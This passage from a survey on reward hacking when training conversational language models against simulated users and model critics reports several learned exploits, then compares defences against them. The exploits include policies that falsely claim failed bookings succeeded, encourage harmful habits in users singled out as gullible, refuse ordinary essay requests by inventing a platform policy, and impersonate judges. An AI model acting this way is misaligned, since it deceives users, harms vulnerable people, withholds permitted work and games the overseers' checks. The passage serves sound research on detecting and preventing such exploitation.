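| 1.0 | Lower | Stable | Stable or improving, and eventually higher than the other policy's |

Zeng and colleagues plot the scores but don't state the values. The low-temperature policy handled benchmark tasks when DeepSeek-V3.2, the simulated customer it was trained with, presented them, but did worse when GPT-4.1 presented the same tasks. Its training reward did not reveal this weakness. The experiment doesn't establish which patterns in DeepSeek-V3.2's behavior the policy relied on, or how it would perform with real customers.

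PPDPP's simulated user runs at temperature zero, which makes it even more predictable. But PPDPP trains for only 1,000 conversations, and its planner picks strategies rather than writing replies. With the settings of LOGIGEN's main experiments, 64 tasks per step and eight attempts at each, 600 steps amount to about 300,000 conversations in which the policy writes every word of its replies.

LOGIGEN's main result also depends on the choice of customer. Its best policy, trained at temperature 1.0, solved 79.5% of the benchmark's tasks, but the same model played the customer in training and testing. Zeng and colleagues compare this with GPT-5's 80.0%, which was measured with GPT-4.1 as the customer. A higher temperature mostly varies the customer's wording, and they suggest that future work also vary the customer's underlying model and personality, and let customers interrupt or make mistakes.

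### Users who reward bad advice

Some real people give good ratings to harmful replies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a policy trains on such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, and had other language models play users who rated its replies. In each round, they trained the model on the best-rated conversations as examples to follow and the worst-rated as examples to avoid.

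In one setting, the policy tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the policy mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted support for a harmful habit such as drug use, and the policy learned to encourage them.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting susceptible. These users rewarded encouragement of the habit, while the others preferred sound advice. The policy learned to encourage the susceptible users and advise the rest properly. It could tell them apart by their background descriptions, which typically presented the susceptible ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The policy also learned to target susceptible users when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

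This behaviour is hard to see in averages. With 2% of users susceptible, a policy that harmed every one of them would still give harmful replies only 2% of the time. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the policy trained with this share of susceptible users scored the same as the original model.

Two safeguards had mixed results. Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data did little to reduce the harm but improved scores on those standard tests. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the policy stopped lying about the ticket and began to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

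A more realistic simulated user would not solve this problem, because the susceptible users represent real people. The mistake is treating a user's approval as proof that the reply was good. Williams and colleagues did not test real users, and they say that one of their settings, where harmful choices always turn out pleasantly, is unrealistic. Their argument holds even if only a small minority of real users reward bad advice.

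A related failure later appeared in a public product, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, whose reward included users' ratings. OpenAI described general flattery, though, rather than the targeting of particular users. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) raises the same concern about simulated users, warning that they often agree with a policy's mistakes, which lets the policy win approval without doing the task. It addresses this by training the simulator to behave more like real users.

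### How realistic simulated users are

Deng and colleagues checked PPDPP's simulated users on 50 conversations from each task. Two annotators compared ChatGPT's messages with the human-written ones in the original datasets. Over whole conversations, they found ChatGPT more natural in 36% of comparisons, the human writer more natural in 18%, and no difference in the rest. They also compared how well the messages fitted the assigned role, and preferred ChatGPT's slightly more often than the human writer's. Neither comparison tests whether the simulated patient reacts to good and bad support as a real patient would.

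More recent work is less favourable to prompted models. Suh and colleagues describe them as poor stand-ins for people because they are predictable, cooperative and unusually well organised. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated users on 2,000 tasks based on real chatbot conversations. It counted a conversation as valid if it covered at least 80% of the task, ended properly, avoided basic errors and convinced at least one of three automatic detectors that a person had written the user's messages. GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted to act as a user, produced valid conversations 6.7% of the time, compared with 46.2% for the paper's own simulator, UserLM-2.0, and 80.2% for real conversations.

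UserLM-2.0 first learned to imitate real users and then went through reinforcement learning, with rewards for staying on task and for sounding natural. Gul and colleagues tried several sources for the second reward:

| Naturalness reward | Conversations that convinced a detector |
| --- | --- |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 68.2% |
| None | 42.0% |
| Language-model judge, comparison with a real conversation | 24.5% |
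| Language-model judge, score from 1 to 5 | 14.0% |
| Detector trained once | 11.3% |
| Detector retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% |

Rewarding the simulator with a judge or a fixed detector made it sound less natural than giving it no naturalness reward, because it exploited its own critic. Against a fixed detector, for instance, it settled on a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts that reliably earned the reward. Retraining the detector prevented the worst of this, but the 71.8% overstates the result. A stricter detector, trained separately to recognise each simulator, gave UserLM-2.0's messages an average 9.4% probability of being human-written, down from 25.3% before reinforcement learning.

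In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, by contrast, Wang and colleagues used a language-model judge and beat earlier training methods in human evaluation. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because people may miss patterns that a trained detector finds.

None of these scores measures whether a simulated user responds sensibly to help. Gul and colleagues gave the detectors only the user's messages, because differences in the assistants' style would otherwise have revealed which conversations were simulated. A simulated patient who cheers up whenever the assistant says something kind could therefore pass as real if her wording is convincing.

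Another approach is to judge a simulator by the policies it trains. Phan and colleagues trained their simulator, MIMESIS, to show 13 patterns of human behaviour at suitable moments. Policies trained with its 9-billion-parameter version did better than policies trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, across eight environments and with all nine unfamiliar simulated users. This is good evidence that the policies did not depend on the behaviour of one simulator, though all nine test users could share a flaw. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that human tests also confirmed the gains from training with simulated users in UserRL, a set of environments that includes persuasion and travel planning.

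### Telling the two faults apart

A developer can test the critic by having another critic, or preferably people, score the same transcripts from the trained policy. A lower score suggests that the policy exploited the original critic, and human scores let the developer estimate $C - H$. The developer can test the simulated user by keeping the critic and having the policy talk to a different simulated user or to real people. LOGIGEN's comparison isolates the effect of the simulated user because its database check is equally accurate whoever plays the customer. A language-model critic may misread the new user's messages, so people should also check some of the new transcripts.

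A more demanding simulated user lowers almost any policy's score, so a drop alone doesn't prove exploitation. RLVER's best policy lost 19.6 points when the demanding user replaced the default one. The untrained model is a poor comparison because it had only 13.3 points to lose. GPT-4o would be a better comparison because it scored 79.9 with the default user. If GPT-4o also lost about 20 points, RLVER's drop would reflect the harder test. If it lost only 5, that would suggest RLVER's policy had adapted to the default user's weakness.

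When the simulated user also supplies the score, as in RLVER, a developer can test its reactions by stopping a conversation just before a reply and continuing it separately with a helpful reply, a bland but kind one and a harmful one. If the mood score rises by about the same amount each time, training on it can't teach the policy to help. Wang, Ma and colleagues ran a related test by giving the same prepared replies to both of their simulated users. The default user's mood rose after 52.4% of the replies and the demanding user's after 33.1%. Only real people's reactions to the same replies could show which simulated user is more realistic.

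## What makes a critic harder to exploit

No one has built a critic without errors, so defences are meant to make the errors harder to find during training or to reduce the reward a policy gets from exploiting them. The only fair way to test a defence is with a measure that was not used in training, and several of the studies below lack one.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score should be harder to fool than one that answers at once. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general instructions, such as requests for essays. They treated a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold-standard judge and had it score about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores. Some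 learned to give the score directly. Others first imitated the large model's written reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning, in which a predicted score $\hat{s}$ earned

$$1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

when the gold-standard score was $s$.

Every policy trained against a judge that answered directly eventually exploited it. With larger judges, the exploitation came later and the gold-standard score peaked higher, but that score still fell as the training reward approached its maximum. Policies trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to do far better. Their gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

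The steep rise did not come from better answers. Liu and colleagues read about 100 outputs from one of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and found that it had stopped doing the tasks and consistently used the same strategy instead. In one example, which the gold-standard judge scored 9, the user asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success. The model refused, claiming that platform policy forbade essays. It then printed a marker suggesting that its response had ended, added a note praising the refusal, and made up a policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for.

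The judge's prompt already warned against outputs crafted to get a high score, and adding rules about this trick didn't help. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, was no harder to fool than gpt-oss-120b. In the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compared answers with those of a baseline model, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

The small judges may have picked up gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning. Policies trained against these judges also fooled gpt-oss-120b, while policies trained against reasoning judges that had never been shown its reasoning fooled only the judge they trained against. The success against GPT-4.1 suggests that other models share some of these weaknesses, although GPT-4.1 comes from the same company.

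The judges' agreement with the gold standard did not predict how policies trained against them would behave. A 14-billion-parameter judge that answered without reasoning first, but had a rubric for each instruction, scored 89.7 for agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect. This was slightly higher than the 89.3 of the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Yet the gold-standard scores of policies trained against the 14-billion-parameter judge fell, while policies trained against the reasoning judge raised theirs by cheating.

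Reasoning also takes a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run its reasoning judge, and 1,200 steps took about 120 hours. Training with a judge that compared replies in pairs took roughly six times as long, and the resulting policy learned to add invented requirements to the user's request and then meet them in its answer.

### Penalties written during training

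Baldo and colleagues assume that the critic will always have flaws and try to catch each exploit as it spreads. Their counselling policy's MindEval score had peaked at 3.69, then fallen to 3.37 as stock phrases came to dominate its replies. Their method, Dynalize, adds a list of penalties that changes during training.

Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, receives 32 recent replies, with the reward model's scores and a label showing which replies beat their group's average. It looks for bad habits in those replies, because training is about to reinforce them, and it can add one new penalty to the list. A smaller model checks every reply against the whole list, and the reward becomes

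$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5\,k,$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $k$ is the number of penalties the reply triggers. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled replies trigger it any more.

Because the reward model was trained on preferences, a difference of 0.5 between two scores corresponds to a predicted probability of about 62% that psychologists will prefer the higher-scoring reply. A reply with one listed habit therefore beats a reply with none only if the reward model gives it more than a 62% chance of being preferred. With two habits, the threshold rises to 73%.

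With the penalties, the policy peaked at 3.92 and finished at 3.80, so its final score was higher than the best score without them. The largest difference was in natural, unformulaic communication, which averaged 3.66 late in training, compared with 2.52 without the penalties. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, simulated the patients and graded the conversations, which could have favoured the method. But when two other language models graded the same conversations, their scores showed similar or larger gains. The method also kept scores high when the policy wrote up to four replies per conversation with a simulated patient.

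The penalties can't prevent an exploit from appearing. Replies starting with "Okay" spread just as they had without penalties until one of the penalties targeted that habit. The most common habits never disappeared completely, and checking every reply takes extra computation. The list of penalties also reflects GLM 5.2's standard of good counselling. One penalty discourages repeated reassurance that an exercise doesn't have to be done perfectly, but some counsellors might defend that reassurance. Only language models graded the results, so clinicians might not agree that the replies improved.

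### Rubrics that change from turn to turn

A fixed question lets one kind of reply earn a high score at every point in a conversation. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, propose CARE, which writes a new rubric for every turn. Each rubric covers understanding the person's situation, acknowledging their feelings and helping them move forward. A small language model sets the weights $w_d$ of these dimensions and writes criteria for each. A second model scores the reply on every criterion, and the reward is

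$$r = \sum_d w_d\,\bar{s}_d,$$

where $\bar{s}_d$ is the average score for dimension $d$.

Suppose a critic scores "That sounds really hard, and I'm here for you" 0.2 for understanding, 0.9 for acknowledging feelings and 0.1 for helping the person move forward. If the weights early in the conversation are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the reward is 0.6. If the person later asks what to do and the last two weights swap, the reward for the same sentence falls to 0.28. A policy that used this sentence throughout the conversation would lose reward, although it could still learn a different stock sentence for each stage.

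The rubric writer learned from 1,500 example rubrics and 2,800 pairs of replies, with three human judgements per pair. Huang and colleagues then replaced RLVER's reward, which came from the simulated user's mood, with CARE's. Three language models graded 7-billion-parameter policies on two tests of emotional support. EMPA measures empathy towards users with particular personalities, and SentientBench comes from the framework behind RLVER's simulated users.

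| Grader | EMPA score: RLVER | EMPA score: with CARE | SentientBench success: RLVER | SentientBench success: with CARE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.1 | 95.8 | 22% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.7 | 83.5 | 24% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.2 | 38.4 | 0% | 30% |

All three graders scored CARE higher, but the EMPA gain was about 70 points under two of them and 19 under GPT-5.5. The policy may have learned some habits that certain graders score higher than others do. CARE also introduces a new scorer and human preference data as well as changing weights, so the comparison is good evidence that its reward is better but weaker evidence that changing the rubric prevents exploitation.

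### A critic whose objections can be checked

In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the critic improves along with the policy, and an outside validator decides which of them wins. The policy learns to write short biographies and computer programs. After it writes a biography, the critic flags one claim as false, and the validator checks that claim against Wikipedia. The critic wins if the claim is false, and otherwise the policy wins. For programs, the critic proposes a test, and the validator runs it.

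The idea is to reward the policy for its weakest point. If $R(a,c)$ is 1 when output $a$ meets requirement $c$ and 0 when it doesn't, an output is fully correct only if

$$\min_c R(a,c) = 1.$$

Checking every requirement takes a lot of work for a biography and is impossible for most programs. If a biography has 20 facts and one is wrong, checking a single fact at random finds the mistake 5% of the time. A critic that checks the kind of fact the policy tends to get wrong can find it far more often.

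When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote eight-sentence biographies, RLAC raised the average share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact during training reached 86.7%, but it needed about 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for RLAC. Training against a conventional reward model reached 72.3%. On programming, RLAC had the highest average scores of the methods compared, using 9% of the training data.

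Wu and colleagues used the same fact-checking system during training and in the final test of the biographies, so the policy and the critic could both have learned its mistakes without the test detecting it. The method also requires a validator. A program can check whether a support system misquoted the patient or a sales system stated the wrong price, so a critic could usefully look for such errors, but no validator can confirm that the patient feels better.

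### Debate between models

Debate does not use a validator. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, one model plays both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who argues that her solution is wrong. The weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. Alice's reward is $r$, the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is $1-r$. Bob is used only in training. Kenton and colleagues explain in a blog post about the work that the deployed system keeps only Alice's first answer.

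Without Bob, Alice learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of her answers contained such comments 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With Bob, Alice did not develop these habits, and the judge's verdicts kept matching the true answers for much longer.

Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, while training on the true answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed

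$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap. Two points is a small gain. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling, because a developer without gold labels can't tell when to stop.

The method introduces a second exploiter, Bob, who writes the critiques. When Kenton and colleagues set no length limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. They had to limit the critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. Even with the limit, Bob used bold type and criticized ambiguous wording. Instructing Bob to confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of training, because agreeing earned no reward.

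When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost up to the level that debate reached with the normal judge. Debate also takes longer to train, partly because half of each batch goes to Bob. Using an existing model to criticize Alice, without training it alongside her, would save time, but it worked no better than having no critic.

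Bob could be useful in a support conversation by pointing out, for example, that the patient thanked the system but never said that the problem had changed. But he could find something to complain about in any conversation, and the judge would have no correct answer to check the complaint against. Kenton and colleagues, who tested debate only on mathematics, warn that persuasive or flattering arguments may be much harder to recognize in tasks without one.

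### KL penalties and gradient regularization

A KL penalty constrains the policy but does not change the critic. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, with the largest of their judges that answer directly, and the policy exploited the judge at every strength.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a different restriction. They argue that exploits are often sharp peaks in the reward. A wrong answer with one odd arrangement of brackets may fool a judge, while nearly identical answers don't. On a sharp peak, a small change to the policy changes the reward a great deal. Training therefore maximizes

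$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert^2,$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $\nabla_\theta J$ is its gradient, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy may move as far as it likes from its starting point, but training steers it towards regions where the reward changes gently.

Ackermann and colleagues trained small models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In one set of runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge with access to the correct answer scored each response from 1 to 5. In the other set, a program checked the answer and its format. The table gives the share of test problems solved.

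| Training | 0.5-billion policy, judge | 1.5-billion policy, judge | 0.5-billion policy, program | 1.5-billion policy, program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, the larger policy almost stopped solving problems, even though its judge had the answers. A KL penalty prevented the collapse and gradient regularization did better, but neither worked as well as training on the program's reward without a penalty. In another comparison, a small policy trained with gradient regularization and a weaker judge did as well as one trained with a stronger judge and no regularization, so regularization might let a developer spend less on the judge.

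The KL penalty's success here is consistent with its failure in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The policies on GSM8K had learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and formatting tags, which the original model rarely wrote, so the KL penalty for them is large. The penalty is much smaller for a natural-sounding exploit, such as the overrated closing line in the running example.

Gradient regularization adds little to training time. In one set of runs it lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. The size of the gradient rose when exploitation began, so measuring it can also help detect exploitation without gold labels.

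Ackermann and colleagues point out that the method could fail, or even encourage exploitation, if the critic is wrong over a broad, flat region. They did not find such a case, but emotional support may well contain one. A critic that overrates reassurance will probably overrate hundreds of wordings of it, so small changes to the policy would hardly affect the reward, and the gradient alarm might not go off. Outside mathematics, they tested the method on single replies to general instructions, where it beat the KL penalty at all three model sizes. GPT-4.1-Nano graded those replies and had also supplied the preferences on which the reward was based.

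### Stopping when an independent measure falls

Early stopping needs no change to the critic or the algorithm. The developer saves the policy at intervals, tests each version on a measure outside the reward and keeps the best one. In the counselling study, this would have kept the policy that scored 3.69 instead of the one that scored 3.37. Dynalize still did better, because it let useful training continue.

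Each test takes time. Baldo and colleagues tested every version in ten-turn conversations with 50 simulated patients. With so few conversations, the highest score will partly reflect luck, so the chosen version needs another test on new cases.

Stopping training early helps only if the measure used to decide when to stop is reliable. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the score from gpt-oss-120b was still rising after the policy had stopped writing essays. A developer who relied on that score would have kept a late version of the policy over the early ones that still wrote essays.

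### Mixing the critic with rules and learned preferences

The best evidence from real conversations comes from a commercial system. In *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model for Fliggy, Alibaba's travel agency. The model contacts hotel managers and tries to persuade them to lower their prices. It must follow a set procedure, quote several similar prices correctly and promise nothing it can't deliver.

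Their method, REPO, combines a reward model trained on human preferences, a language-model judge and a set of programmed rules. The judge scores such things as style and whether the system followed the procedure. The rules check prices and format and look for forbidden terms. The reward model remains in charge, and the other two adjust its score $R$:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R\left(1 \pm \frac{E}{100}\right).$$

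Here $E$ is the sum of the judge's and the rules' scores, clipped to the range −100 to 100. The sign is plus when $R$ is positive and minus when $R$ is negative, so a higher $E$ always raises the total. If $R$ is 0.8 and $E$ is −70, the total is 0.24.

Because the judge can at most double a good score or cancel a bad one, a policy can't earn much by fooling the judge alone. The same limit weakens the rules, because a charming reply that breaks a serious rule can fall to zero but not below, and the rules have no effect when the reward model gives exactly zero.

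Zeng and colleagues edit the judge's instructions and add rules when they find new failures. For example, they told the judge to penalize the system for discussing only one price in a call when it had several to negotiate. GLM 5.2 does this work in Dynalize, faster than people but without their knowledge of the business.

Three experts rated 30 conversations from the live service. REPO averaged 4.63 out of 5, compared with 4.30 for GRPO and 3.43 for the original model. Of 45 conversations chosen because an earlier model had failed on them, REPO fixed 34 without leaving any noticeable problem, and GRPO fixed 20.

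The company then ran a randomized comparison on 9,653 real customer conversations, using outcomes that don't depend on a critic or a simulated user. The share of hotels that responded after the system's opening message rose from 46.7% to 58.9%. The share of price requests that ended in agreement rose from 19.3% to 25.3%, a rate Zeng and colleagues describe as comparable to that of human negotiators.

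However, the trial compared the new system with the company's older dialogue system, which worked by recognizing the other person's intentions. It therefore shows that the new system is better for the business, but not how much of the gain comes from mixing rewards. We also can't tell from an agreement whether the hotel manager felt misled. Data on complaints, cancelled agreements and later dealings with the same hotels would help to answer that.

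### Learning from the words themselves

A critic may write that one reply was "warm, but never asked what happened" and that another "asked good questions, but sounded cold". If both comments map to a score of 0.5, the policy can't learn the difference between them. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains models on the comments themselves instead of converting them to scores.

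One method trains a model to reproduce its own past responses when given the instruction and the feedback each response received, so it learns which kinds of response lead to which kinds of comment. The developer then gives it a new instruction together with the feedback the response should earn, such as "warm, and asked what happened". In a second stage, the model writes responses to instructions paired with positive feedback, receives new comments on those responses, and trains on the results. In pilot experiments with single responses, this method matched or beat GRPO.

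Luo and colleagues suggest that the method avoids the risk of reward hacking, but their own formula gives reason for doubt. With ideal training, the probability of response $o$ to instruction $x$ becomes

$$\pi(o \mid x, c^+) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p(c^+ \mid x, o),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $p(c^+ \mid x, o)$ is the chance that the critic responds with praise. A response that the critic wrongly praises becomes more likely, just as it would with a numerical reward.

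In the running example, 1% of replies contain the overrated line. The critic praises all of these replies and 30% of the others. The first stage raises the line's share to 3.3%. Each ideal round of the second stage multiplies the line's odds by another 3.3, so after three rounds it appears in about 55% of replies. More detailed comments could still help if they lead the critic to detect that the line is empty, but the protection would then come from a better critic rather than from the absence of numerical scores.

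### A practical sequence

The evidence for these defences comes from very different tasks, and few of the tests involved conversation.

| Defence | Tested on | Quality measured by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking flaws by exposure | Mathematics | Correct answers |
| Judges that reason | Single replies to instructions | Language models, then people reading outputs |
| Evolving penalties | Counselling, story writing | Language models |
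| Changing rubrics | Emotional support | Language models |
| Critic with a validator | Biographies, programming | Fact checks, program tests |
| Debate | Mathematics | Correct answers |
| Gradient regularization | Mathematics, single replies | Correct answers, language models |
| Mixed rewards | Price negotiation | Experts, real customers |

No one has tested the following sequence as a whole, but each step has some support.

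Before training, the developer can audit the critic using conversations that people agree have failed. The developer adds things the critic might overrate to copies of these conversations, such as a reassuring closing line, a claim that the problem is solved, flattery or an invented rule, and measures how often each addition makes the critic accept a conversation it had correctly rejected. If the critic can also end conversations, it should give a verdict after every turn during the audit, as it would in training.

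The next step is to count how often the starting policy produces each pattern, especially in difficult cases, where honest replies earn few rewards. A sample of 3,000 replies has a 95% chance of containing a pattern that occurs once in 1,000 replies. Together with the audit, these counts give each pattern's exposure, and the pattern with the highest exposure deserves attention first. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern their judge accepted most readily, the policy still exploited the same pattern it had exploited before the block. Blocking the pattern with the highest exposure delayed exploitation and shifted it to another pattern, so the developer should rank the remaining patterns again after each repair. Counting is simpler for a planner that only picks strategies, because the developer can list every action.

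Training needs monitoring because the audit covers only the flaws that someone thought of. A program can track reply length, common openings and gradient size, while a language model looks for new habits among the highest-scoring replies. Rules should replace the critic for checking facts that a program can verify, such as prices and bookings. Training with varied simulated users makes it harder for the policy to rely on one user's quirks. The developer should also save earlier versions of the policy in case the latest one has been exploiting the critic for some time. Counselling experiments support using penalties that change during training, and the hotel system supports using rules, but the evidence for using gradient size as a warning is mathematical.

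The final test needs new cases, a different simulated user and a critic from another model family that supplied neither rewards nor training examples. People should rate whole conversations blind, and where the system has real users, a randomized trial should measure its effects on them. Someone should also read a random sample of the raw outputs, even if the scores are good. Liu and colleagues' policy scored well with two judges that weren't used in its training, and people discovered that it was refusing to write essays only by reading its answers.
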